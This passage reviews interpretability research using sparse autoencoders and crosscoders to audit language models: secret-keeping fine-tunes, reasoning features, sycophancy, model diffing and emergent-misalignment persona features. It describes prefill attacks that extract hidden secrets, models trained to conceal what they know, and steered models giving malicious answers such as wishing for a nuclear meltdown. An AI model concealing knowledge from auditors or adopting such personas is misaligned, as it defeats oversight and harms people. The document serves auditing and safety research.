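The training examples taught each model to act on its secret but refuse to reveal it. The examples for the Taboo and gender models never stated the secret, so those models had to infer it. On tasks that require the secret, all three models did about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt.

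The auditor was a smaller language model that saw one response and knew what kind of secret to look for. In some trials it also received information from inside the secret-keeping model. For this, Cywiński and colleagues took features from public SAEs at one middle layer and ranked them by

score = average strength on the chosen tokens × log(1 / share of all tokens on which the feature is active).

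A feature with strength 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. A feature with strength 3 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 3 × 6.9 = 20.7, so it ranks higher. The auditor received either the top features' descriptions or the tokens closest to their directions. Another method, the logit lens, needs no dictionary because it projects the activation itself onto the vocabulary and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

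They compared these with black-box methods, which use only text. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In a related attack, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. This may work because the model learned to keep the secret only in its own answers.

### What the auditor could recover

On ordinary requests, both the SAE features and the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from the original models didn't help, except in the Base64 setting, because the original Llama can already decode some Base64. In some cases it misled the auditor. This comparison with the original models shows that the useful information came from the secret training and not just from the prompt.

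On prompts that directly pressed the model to reveal its secret, the prefill-type attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in the gender and Base64 settings. The internal methods also beat the auditor's baseline in those settings, but by a smaller margin. Guessing gives 50 per cent in the gender setting. In the Base64 setting, GPT-4 rated how close each of the five guesses came to the instruction, and only the best one counted. No method worked well on the Taboo model, although prefilling improved when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

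Cywiński and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why reading the internals helped less on direct questions. A model can refuse to name its secret word without computing it, so the word may be absent from the internals on many of these prompts. They also found that lists of tokens were more useful than feature descriptions, which is unsurprising for one-word secrets. Token lists may not have the same advantage for a secret plan or motive.

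The setting is quite artificial. Each secret came from a single round of fine-tuning, whereas a secret that arose during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model. The auditor saw only one response, and a longer conversation might have exposed the secret without any special method. The Taboo hints are sometimes enough to identify the word.

The training data can also make the internal methods look better than they are. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models only on material related to the models' secrets. This biased the activations towards the secrets and, they say, made the internal methods "unrealistically effective" on Taboo. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. Anyone who tests features on a specially trained model needs a similar precaution.

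The biggest objection is that a one-line prefill did better than the SAE in two of the three settings, so the experiments don't show that an auditor needs features. An auditor might need them for a model that resists prefilling, but Cywiński and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Reasoning features in a DeepSeek-R1 model

Reasoning models often write words like "wait" and "maybe" while working through a problem. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026; first preprint March 2025) hypothesised that these words mark moments of reasoning inside the model. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason like DeepSeek's much larger R1. They trained their own SAE with 65,536 features at layer 19, on a mixture of chats and reasoning traces.

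To build a list of words, they compared R1's traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that were much more common in the traces and indicated reasoning. They then scored each feature by

ReasonScore = (share near the words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere).

The "share near the words" is the feature's share of all feature activity from two tokens before a listed word to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words. It is 1 if the feature is equally active on all ten and 0 if it is active on only one. A feature equally active on only two of the words has H = log 2 / log 10 = 0.30, which cuts the first term to 43 per cent of its value.

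Galichin and colleagues manually reviewed the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered with each one on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, adding the feature at twice its highest recorded strength. Nine features improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference and eight reduced it by up to 4 points. They then ran a full test of the nine, plus one feature that shortened the answers, on three benchmarks, including AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA (hard science questions). The table shows some of the results, with accuracy based on a majority vote over four responses.

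| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Thousands of tokens on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4, 3.9, 7.9 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1, 3.4, 6.7 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7, 4.1, 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1, 4.7, 9.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0, 3.6, 7.5 |

The abstract reports a 2.2 per cent gain in accuracy and reasoning traces 20.5 per cent longer. Both figures are for MATH-500, but the accuracy gain comes from feature 4395 and the extra length from feature 16778. Feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME, and its answers were shorter than usual.

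AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that gain means 20 right answers instead of 16. If the two runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time. The nine features were chosen for doing well on MATH-500, so their results on that benchmark are not an independent test. Six of the nine improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, which looks more convincing, but every feature was compared with the same unsteered run, so one unlucky baseline would make them all look good. Steering with random features at a matching strength would have been a better comparison.

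Galichin and colleagues also checked whether the 46 features existed before reasoning training. They trained an SAE on the base Llama model and ordinary text, then continued the training with the reasoning model, reasoning text or both. They counted a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature in the new SAE.

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
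|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | 60% or 51%, depending on the order of training |

This is evidence against the simplest word-based explanation, since the base model processed the same words and the SAE found almost none of the features. But it doesn't show that the features represent reasoning, because reasoning training might also have changed how the model represents the word "wait" in a trace.

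### Reasoning, or the words that come with it?

Ma and colleagues argue that sparse dictionaries tend to pick up words like "wait" even when the model represents much more. Suppose an activation during reasoning has a component of size 3 for "wait" and another of size 3 for the content of the reasoning. Because the content varies a great deal, it is spread over 100 directions with a size of 0.3 in each (√(100 × 0.3²) = 3). Suppose also that each active feature adds a penalty of 1. Leaving out the "wait" feature adds 9 to the squared error, which is more than the penalty, so training keeps it. Leaving out one of the content features adds only 0.09, so training drops all 100. Ma and colleagues prove similar results for SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths and for Top-k SAEs. The proofs assume a fixed, ideal set of directions, so they show how the problem could arise but not how often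 it does.

To see whether this happens in practice, they tested six models in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The models included chat versions of Gemma 3 4B and 12B with Gemma Scope 2, and the DeepSeek model with the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained. In each combination, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, to pick the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from general web text.

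For each feature, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly in reasoning traces, then inserted a few of them into web text. They measured the effect, d, as the rise in the feature's average strength divided by the standard deviation. If the average rises from 1 to 3 and the standard deviation is 2, then d = 1, which they count as a large effect. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens and used the largest effect as each feature's result. The table gives the number of features, out of 100, in each category.

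| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | General questions | 33 | 8 | 15 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | General questions | 47 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
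| DeepSeek distilled 8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |

The paper's headline result is that 45 to 90 per cent of the features respond when a few tokens are inserted into unrelated text, but this includes small effects. Counting only large effects, the range for the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models is 23 to 66 per cent, which is still a large share.

A further test used 248 of the features that had barely responded to inserted tokens. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what each feature responds to, then looked for evidence that the feature didn't track reasoning. It wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and it paraphrased the reasoning traces that had activated the feature most strongly. A text without reasoning counted as a success if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum strength on the original traces.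 A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early after three successes of each kind.

None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". The paraphrases are the more important half of this test because a feature that stops activating when the same argument is reworded can't be tracking the argument alone.

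The experiment has some limitations. The method selected features by their highest strength anywhere in a 64-token passage, which favours features that spike on one word over features that stay moderately active throughout an argument. The definition of a reasoning feature is also strict, and a determined search for counterexamples might reject many features that people find useful. Running the same search on a feature with an undisputed label, such as one for Chinese text, would show how strict the test is. Because the 100 features weren't selected by ReasonScore, the experiment tests the SAE from the earlier study but not the 46 features that study chose. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features.

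Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked features. The results are worse than the minimal changes the abstract describes.

| Benchmark | No steering | Feature 0 | Feature 578 | Feature 1053 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 20.2% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. A score of 13.6 per cent suggests that steering stopped the model from giving usable answers. Without random features for comparison, it's unclear whether the low score came from these particular features or from an edit that was too strong.

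Improved accuracy wouldn't show that a feature does more than trigger particular words, either. A feature that only makes the model write "wait" can lead to better answers, because the word becomes part of the input and the model may go on to check its work. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple wording changes substantially improved scores on these benchmarks. Anyone who claims that a feature does more should compare steering with inserting "wait" directly into the text.

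### Sycophancy and matched prompts

Similar problems arise with sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) studies sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope's MLP dictionaries. It trains a linear probe to detect sycophancy from each feature's highest and average strength, and fine-tunes the models to resist it.

The data is built from questions in public question-and-answer collections. Gemini answered two versions of each question, one of which contained a false belief. The two answers may therefore differ in sycophancy, but the prompts also differ in whether the user says something false. A probe given both prompts could score well just by detecting the false belief. For fine-tuning, *A Few Bad Neurons* avoids this mismatch by pairing the non-sycophantic answers with reworded versions of the false-belief prompts. The same precaution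 would help when selecting features, where the best comparison is between an answer that agrees with the false belief and one that corrects it.

### Association, effect and ordinary use

The evidence from these studies differs in kind as well as strength:

| Features | Association with the behaviour | Effect of an edit | Ordinary use by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown entities (Ferrando and colleagues) | Strong, across four types of entity | Large on refusals in the 2B model, weaker in others | Some evidence, from removing the "unknown" direction |
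| Uncertainty before an answer (Ferrando and colleagues) | Moderate | Not tested | Not tested |
| Secret knowledge (Cywiński and colleagues) | Useful to an auditor in most settings | Not tested | Not tested |
| 46 reasoning features (Galichin and colleagues) | Strong with reasoning words, unclear with reasoning | Small gains, without random features for comparison | Not tested |
| Top-ranked reasoning candidates (Ma and colleagues) | Strong with typical phrasing, not with reasoning itself | No gains and some large losses | Not tested |

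The results on entity features come closest to showing that a model uses a feature in ordinary operation. A more precise test would give the chat model questions it normally declines, with the "unknown" feature set to its average strength on known names. This keeps the feature within its natural range, so if the model then answered many of the questions, the feature's normal variation would be part of the reason it declines. For reasoning, one could set a feature to zero throughout an ordinary trace and check whether the model makes more mistakes than it does when a random feature of similar strength is set to zero.

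## Finding what fine-tuning changed inside a model

Galichin and colleagues used model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two versions of a model, to check whether their reasoning features existed before reasoning training. Many behaviours that people worry about arise during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the initial training on general text, so the changes it makes are probably limited, and finding them may be easier than explaining the whole model.

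### The basic comparison

With a single dictionary, the comparison has four steps:

1. Run the same prompts through both versions and record the activations at one layer.
2. Encode both sets of activations with the same SAE.
3. Average each feature's strength over all tokens and prompts, and subtract the old version's average from the new one's.
4. Edit the features that changed most, in either direction, and see whether the behaviour changes.

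Both versions read the same text, so differences in topic or length can't explain the result. But fine-tuning changes much besides the behaviour of interest. Here are made-up average strengths for a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, with a second copy fine-tuned on good medical advice for comparison:

| Feature | Original | Good advice | Bad advice | Bad minus original | Bad minus good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
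| Medical terms | 1 | 5 | 5 | +4 | 0 |
| Jailbreak persona | 0 | 1 | 3 | +3 | +2 |
| Refusal | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | −3 | −2.5 |

The feature for medical terms differs most between the fine-tuned model and the original, but it is unrelated to the advice being bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the well-behaved copy instead of the original.

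An SAE trained only on the original model can miss what fine-tuning added. One alternative is a crosscoder trained on both the original and fine-tuned models. Another is an SAE trained on the difference between their activations, which cancels out whatever the two models share. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares these two designs on SmolLM2-360M, a very small open-weight model.

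### How a crosscoder can report a false difference

A crosscoder for two models gives each feature one strength f but two decoder directions, one per model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied the usual way of reading these, which compares their lengths:

Δ_norm = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

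A value of 0.5 means the lengths are equal, and a feature above 0.9 counts as "chat-only". Papers don't all use the same ratio. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, divides ‖d_base‖ by the sum of the two lengths. For a base length of 2 and a chat length of 5, the first formula gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.29, so a cut-off for one formula can't be used with the other.

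The original crosscoders had an L1 penalty proportional to f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). This can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty on vector length reduces the base model's vector to zero even though the base model has the concept. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the base model's activation and one of length 5 to the chat model's, with f = 1 and a penalty of 4 per unit of length. Training minimises (2 − b)² + 4b for the base length b, which gives b = 0, and (5 − c)² + 4c for the chat length c, which gives c = 3. Δ_norm is then 1 instead of 0.8.

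The second is latent decoupling, in which a concept that both models share is split into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If both models represent a concept identically, with strength 3 and a direction of length 1, the penalty for one shared feature is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The penalty for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature together is 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6, so it doesn't favour the shared feature. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a chat-only feature had nearly the same direction.

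They check for both errors with a method called latent scaling. For each chat-only feature, it finds the multiple β of f · d_chat that best fits each model's activations h:

β = Σ f (d_chat · h) / (Σ f² · ‖d_chat‖²)

ν = β_base / β_chat

Suppose the feature is active with strength 1 on ten tokens. If the concept is present at full size on all ten in the chat model and on seven in the base model, ν is 0.7. A truly chat-specific feature has a ν near 0. Applying the same calculation separately to the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling. The concept remains in the error if the problem is shrinkage, and in the reconstruction, where other features represent it, if the problem is decoupling.

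To fix this, they train the crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize length, and it counts a decoupled pair as two active features instead of one. The table shows how many features each crosscoder classified as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and what share of those were false (ν above 0.6).

| Change | L1: reported | L1: false | BatchTopK: reported | BatchTopK: false |
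|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base to chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 1.5B, more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The training may have added new features despite the zeros in the last two rows. Crosscoders favour shared features even with BatchTopK, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, which is more than a feature that reduces it by 1.0 in only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tries to correct for this bias by partitioning the dictionary in advance.

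### What chat training added to Gemma 2 2B

The chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder respond to quite specific situations. One is active when the user states something false. Another responds to questions about the model's own feelings, with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Several relate to refusal but have different triggers. One of these responds to requests for harmful instructions, and another responds to stereotypes, with a strength of 48 on a remark about disliking French people and 0 on a question about building a bomb. Other features respond to jokes, requests for a summary and the length of answer the user wants.

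Minder and colleagues asked the chat model "How do I make cheese?" while steering it with each refusal feature in turn. The harmful-request feature made the model decline on the grounds that cheese-making needs special knowledge and safety precautions. The stereotype feature made it warn against generalising about groups of people. In both cases the model still went on to discuss cheese. This is only one prompt, but the two responses match the features' triggers well.

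They also tested the features together by taking the base model's activation, swapping in the chat version of selected features, and letting the later layers of the chat model finish the computation. Swapping in every feature removed 78 per cent of the gap between these predictions and the chat model's own near the start of the response, and 59 per cent over the whole response. They then ranked the 3,176 features with the highest Δ_norm and split them into halves. Near the start of the response, the top half removed 50 per cent of the gap and the bottom half 6 per cent, so in this crosscoder the ranking identifies features that matter to the chat model's predictions.

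Over whole responses, however, the chat model's reconstruction error removed slightly more of the gap than its features did, so much of what chat training changed is missing from the dictionary. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A simpler edit, copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone, worked as well as adding the top half of the features, or slightly better.

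A crosscoder also can't tell whether a chat-only feature is a new concept or an old one that has become active in new contexts.

### When features move but nobody tests the behaviour

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used fixed Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to study ordinary fine-tuning. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task. Three of the tasks, logical inference, school mathematics and refusing harmful requests, had 2,000 examples each. The fourth, calling software tools, had only 50.

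Activations pointed in nearly the same direction before and after training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at the three layers tested. The SAE strengths changed much more, with similarity at layer 22 falling to 0.56 for logical inference and 0.71 for mathematics and refusals. Chopra takes this as evidence of substantial changes in meaning that don't show up in the raw activations.

But thresholds could produce much of this effect. Suppose two features at right angles have scores of 4.6 and 4.4, and thresholds of 4.5. If training swaps the scores, the activation hardly changes (its cosine similarity to the original is 0.999), but the SAE strengths go from (4.6, 0) to (0, 4.6), which have a similarity of 0. Comparing fine-tuning with random changes of the same size would test whether it does more than this.

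Chopra found the main directions of change, shifted the original activations along the most disruptive ones and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted the features by their Neuronpedia labels. Many of the features had no obvious link to the task. At layer 22, four of the ten features for logical inference had labels about computer code. For the refusal training, only two of the 40 features at layers 7 and 22 had safety-related labels.

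Safety training switched 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, so the paper concludes that it differs from the other tasks by mostly affecting early layers. But the method keeps the top ten features for each disruptive direction, so these totals reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The SAE strengths for refusals changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as they did for the other tasks. The study neither measured whether the fine-tuned models behaved differently nor edited any features during generation, so it can't show whether these features explain a change in behaviour.

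### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have measured how fine-tuning changes behaviour in the case of emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying it wished to enslave humanity. Training on bad medical, legal or financial advice can have the same effect.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared GPT-4o, a closed model, before and after fine-tuning that made it misbehave. It found "misaligned persona" features that had become more active, most notably one for a toxic persona. Steering with these features could increase or reduce the misbehaviour, and further training on a small amount of harmless data reversed it.

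Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, partly replicated this in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and released their SAEs. Their method differs from OpenAI's in several ways:

| | OpenAI | Arditi and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the SAE | Base version of GPT-4o | Chat versions of Llama and Qwen |
| SAE training text | Pretraining data only | About 70% pretraining data, 30% chats, 0.5% harmful examples |
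| Features | 2.1 million | 131,072 |
| SAE training tokens | About 200 times as many | 500 million |
| Measure of change | Average feature strength over the whole prompt | Average activation at the last token before the response |

After fine-tuning each model on bad medical advice, they subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's. They then ranked every feature by the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and this difference, and kept the top 200. The ranking doesn't use the encoder, so a feature can rank high without being active on any of the prompts.

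For each of the 200 features, they measured how much steering changed the model's choices on 32 questions with a good and a bad option, such as returning a lost wallet or keeping the cash. The features with the largest effects were around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. They used labels written by Claude to help pick ten features from one layer of each model.

One of the Llama features is active on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to act evil. When the model was steered with this feature and asked for a wish, it wished for a nuclear meltdown. Steering with a manipulation feature made the model describe how it would isolate and blame disobedient subjects if it ruled the world. Another of the ten features just produces nonsense, such as advising someone who wanted quick money to fold a paper clip 17 times.

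Each feature is a small part of the total change. The best match in Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.134, so it accounts for 0.134², or under 2 per cent, of the squared length of the difference. Together, the ten features would account for about 11 per cent if they were at right angles. Yet setting all ten to zero significantly reduced misaligned answers in each model without making the text incoherent. Some misaligned answers remained, and the post includes no comparison with removing ten random features.

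The selection was fairly stable. When Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of Llama's top 200 features were the same every time, including all ten chosen features. For Qwen, 158 were the same, including five of its ten chosen features.

To the researchers' surprise, training on good medical advice also strengthened many of the misalignment features, though less than bad advice did. They suggest, with very low confidence, that the chat model normally suppresses these features so strongly that any fine-tuning strengthens them a little.

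### Does the change in a feature predict its effect?

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four models on either good or subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security, so the harmful versions can be compared with well-behaved ones. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, and the others almost never did. They used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for Llama and Qwen, and Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

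Most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most had no apparent connection to misalignment. Vetter and colleagues read the labels, chose about 30 candidates per model, and used them to steer the model's well-behaved version. About a fifth of the candidates caused misaligned answers. Steering with a jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning.

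For comparison, they steered with random features from the same top 200. In the three models for which they give figures, the highest misalignment rates reached with coherent text averaged 0.2 per cent or less for the random features and between 2.2 and 4.6 per cent for the chosen ones. This is good evidence that steering alone doesn't cause misalignment. But both groups came from the features that had changed most, so the experiment shows the value of reading labels but doesn't test the value of measuring the change. Among the candidates, features that had changed more did not steer better. A jailbreak feature that fine-tuning had not changed might work equally well, and testing some of those would show how much comparing the models contributes.

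Three of the four successful Llama features were also on Arditi and Chen's list. Both groups used the same SAE, so the overlap shows that two ways of ranking features agree. It doesn't show that a different SAE would contain the same features.

Reversing misalignment is a better test of what the fine-tuned model uses. In Gemma 2, subtracting a feature for megalomaniac declarations cut misaligned answers to about 1 per cent in all three domains. But subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen didn't reliably remove it, so those models may be misaligned for other reasons.

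Raising features for safety or the assistant's identity that had fallen during training also reduced misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar result for several of the 1,000 features at the bottom of its ranking.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that strongly activates the misalignment features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. Strong activation on a text is therefore not enough to predict what training on it will do.

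Two other papers support the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned version exists. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a persona direction between Qwen2.5 models that shared only their pretraining. The transplanted direction had a small but real effect, producing misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. Removing a model's own direction had a larger effect, roughly halving a misalignment rate of 21 per cent.

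### Reading the difference without a dictionary

Looking directly at the difference in activations may be enough to find what narrow fine-tuning changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, then interpreted it by converting it into a list of related words and by steering the fine-tuned model with it.

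One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The words associated with what fine-tuning had changed inside it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When researchers steered the model while asking for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, including 20 that had learned false facts, six with emergent misalignment and six Taboo models like those described earlier. A GPT-5 agent had to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With the word lists, the steered text and five prompts to each model, it identified the general purpose for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

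A dictionary can separate changes that an average difference mixes together, such as the two refusal triggers in Gemma 2 2B, and show which texts activate each one. It may also help with rare behaviours. If fine-tuning adds a vector of length 10 on one prompt in a thousand, the average difference has a length of only 0.01, which unrelated changes would easily hide. A crosscoder could give that vector its own feature, and the texts that activate the feature most strongly would reveal the trigger. But a researcher would have to rank features by their highest activation, because ranking by average change would also miss this feature.

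A dictionary is probably most useful when the fine-tuning was broad. The difference method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, whereas the crosscoder found many interpretable chat features. However, neither paper compared the two methods directly on this task.

### Why laboratory models may be too easy

The weak result on chat training suggests that the 91 per cent success rate depends on how researchers make these test models. When all the training examples share a subject, a model can reduce its loss by always representing that subject, even on unrelated text. To test this explanation, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the difference with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the difference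 was a form of overfitting. They got slightly worse in Gemma 3 1B, but replacing the component along the comparison directions worsened them about as much.

Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. Adding just 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 about a false fact already made a large difference. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average score for identifying the training fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. But the models also learned the false facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B.

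The studies of emergent misalignment may have the same problem, because they fine-tune on a single kind of harmful example. A company's fine-tuning data covers many tasks, so a harmful tendency in that data would probably leave a weaker trace, spread over more features. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while the test model still learns the intended behaviour, a precaution that Cywiński and colleagues took.

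## Using features to select data, guide training and analyse benchmarks

The studies above used features to find out what training had changed. Developers can also use features earlier, to choose test questions, collect training data or decide what to penalise during training. *Qwen-Scope* describes experiments of all three kinds. The results are the developers' own, and no outside group appears to have repeated them yet.

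### Comparing benchmarks by the features they activate

Developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, many times while training a model. They can save computation by dropping redundant questions. The Qwen Team gives the example of two school problems, one about the percentage of spools of thread that are blue and one about the percentage of socks that are red. A model that solves one will almost certainly solve the other.

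Measuring this redundancy directly requires scores from many models. Let τₙ be the average Kendall correlation between the ranking of the models on n random questions and their ranking on all N. It is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The redundancy is the average over all subset sizes:

R = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N) / N

The feature-based alternative needs only one model and its SAE. The Qwen Team runs each question through the model and lists the features active on the last token. The benchmark's footprint F is the union of these lists. If cₙ is the average share of the footprint that n random questions cover, the feature redundancy is

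R̂ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / |F|.

Suppose a benchmark has two questions that each activate features 1 and 2. Either question alone covers the whole footprint, so R̂ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If the second question activates features 3 and 4 instead, R̂ = (0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.375.

Across 17 benchmarks, R̂ had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with R. Benchmark size may explain part of this correlation. If 200 questions are enough to rank the models, R will be higher for a benchmark of 20,000 questions than for one of 400. R̂ also tends to rise with size, because later questions activate fewer new features. Size can't be the whole explanation, since GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems, is more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000 questions. But it would help to know how well the number of questions alone predicts R.

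The models were 26 checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining and different data mixes. More training tends to improve scores on every benchmark, so these checkpoints may be easier to rank than finished models from different companies.

To compare two benchmarks, the Qwen Team calculates how much of A's footprint B covers:

overlap(A, B) = |F(A) ∩ F(B)| / |F(A)|

MATH, a set of competition problems, covers 63 per cent of GSM8K's footprint, while GSM8K covers only 10 per cent of MATH's. Both percentages count the same shared features, so MATH's footprint must be about six times as large. The Qwen Team concludes that anyone who uses MATH can drop GSM8K. That seems too strong, because 37 per cent of GSM8K's features are not in MATH's footprint. A footprint that large would also cover part of almost any benchmark, so the overlap between MATH and an unrelated benchmark would be a useful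 comparison.

The team also tested whether benchmarks with similar footprints give models similar scores. For this, it divided the number of shared features by the size of the smaller footprint. Over 28 pairs of benchmarks, this overlap had a correlation of 0.68 with the similarity of the scores. Better models do better on everything, though, so even unrelated benchmarks have similar scores. The team corrected for this by using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, as a measure M of general ability:

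ρ(A, B | M) = (ρ_AB − ρ_AM ρ_BM) / √((1 − ρ_AM²)(1 − ρ_BM²))

For example, if all three correlations are 0.9, the corrected one is (0.9 − 0.81)/0.19 = 0.47. After the correction, the correlation between footprint overlap and score similarity rose to 0.755. Overlap therefore accounts for a little over half of the variation in score similarity. That makes it a reasonable guide to which benchmarks to compare more carefully, but it isn't enough to justify dropping a benchmark.

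### Classifying toxic text

Developers need to recognise unwanted text to filter it from training data. The Qwen Team built a toxicity classifier from the features of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, using texts in 13 languages. For each language, the team selected features using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and tested them on 500 of each.

A feature fires on a text if it is active on any token. The team ranked the features at each layer by the difference between the shares of toxic and clean texts on which they fire. Ferrando and colleagues used the same method for known and unknown entities. The team kept between one and ten features, and the classifier labels a text toxic if any of them fires. The classifier has no trained weights, and a user can trace each decision to a particular feature and token.

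For English, the best F1 score was above 0.90 in both models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that are flagged). Half the test texts are toxic, so the baseline for comparison is 0.67, the score from flagging every text. Using more than a few features helped little. This makes sense because the rule flags a text if any one feature fires. If ten features each fire independently on 2 per cent of clean texts, the classifier will wrongly flag 18 per cent of them.

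Those F1 scores are slightly too high because they come from the layer that did best on the test texts. But when the team chose a layer in advance, by taking the one whose best feature had the largest difference, they usually got the best layer or one close to it. Combining the top features of several layers helped most in languages where no single layer worked well.

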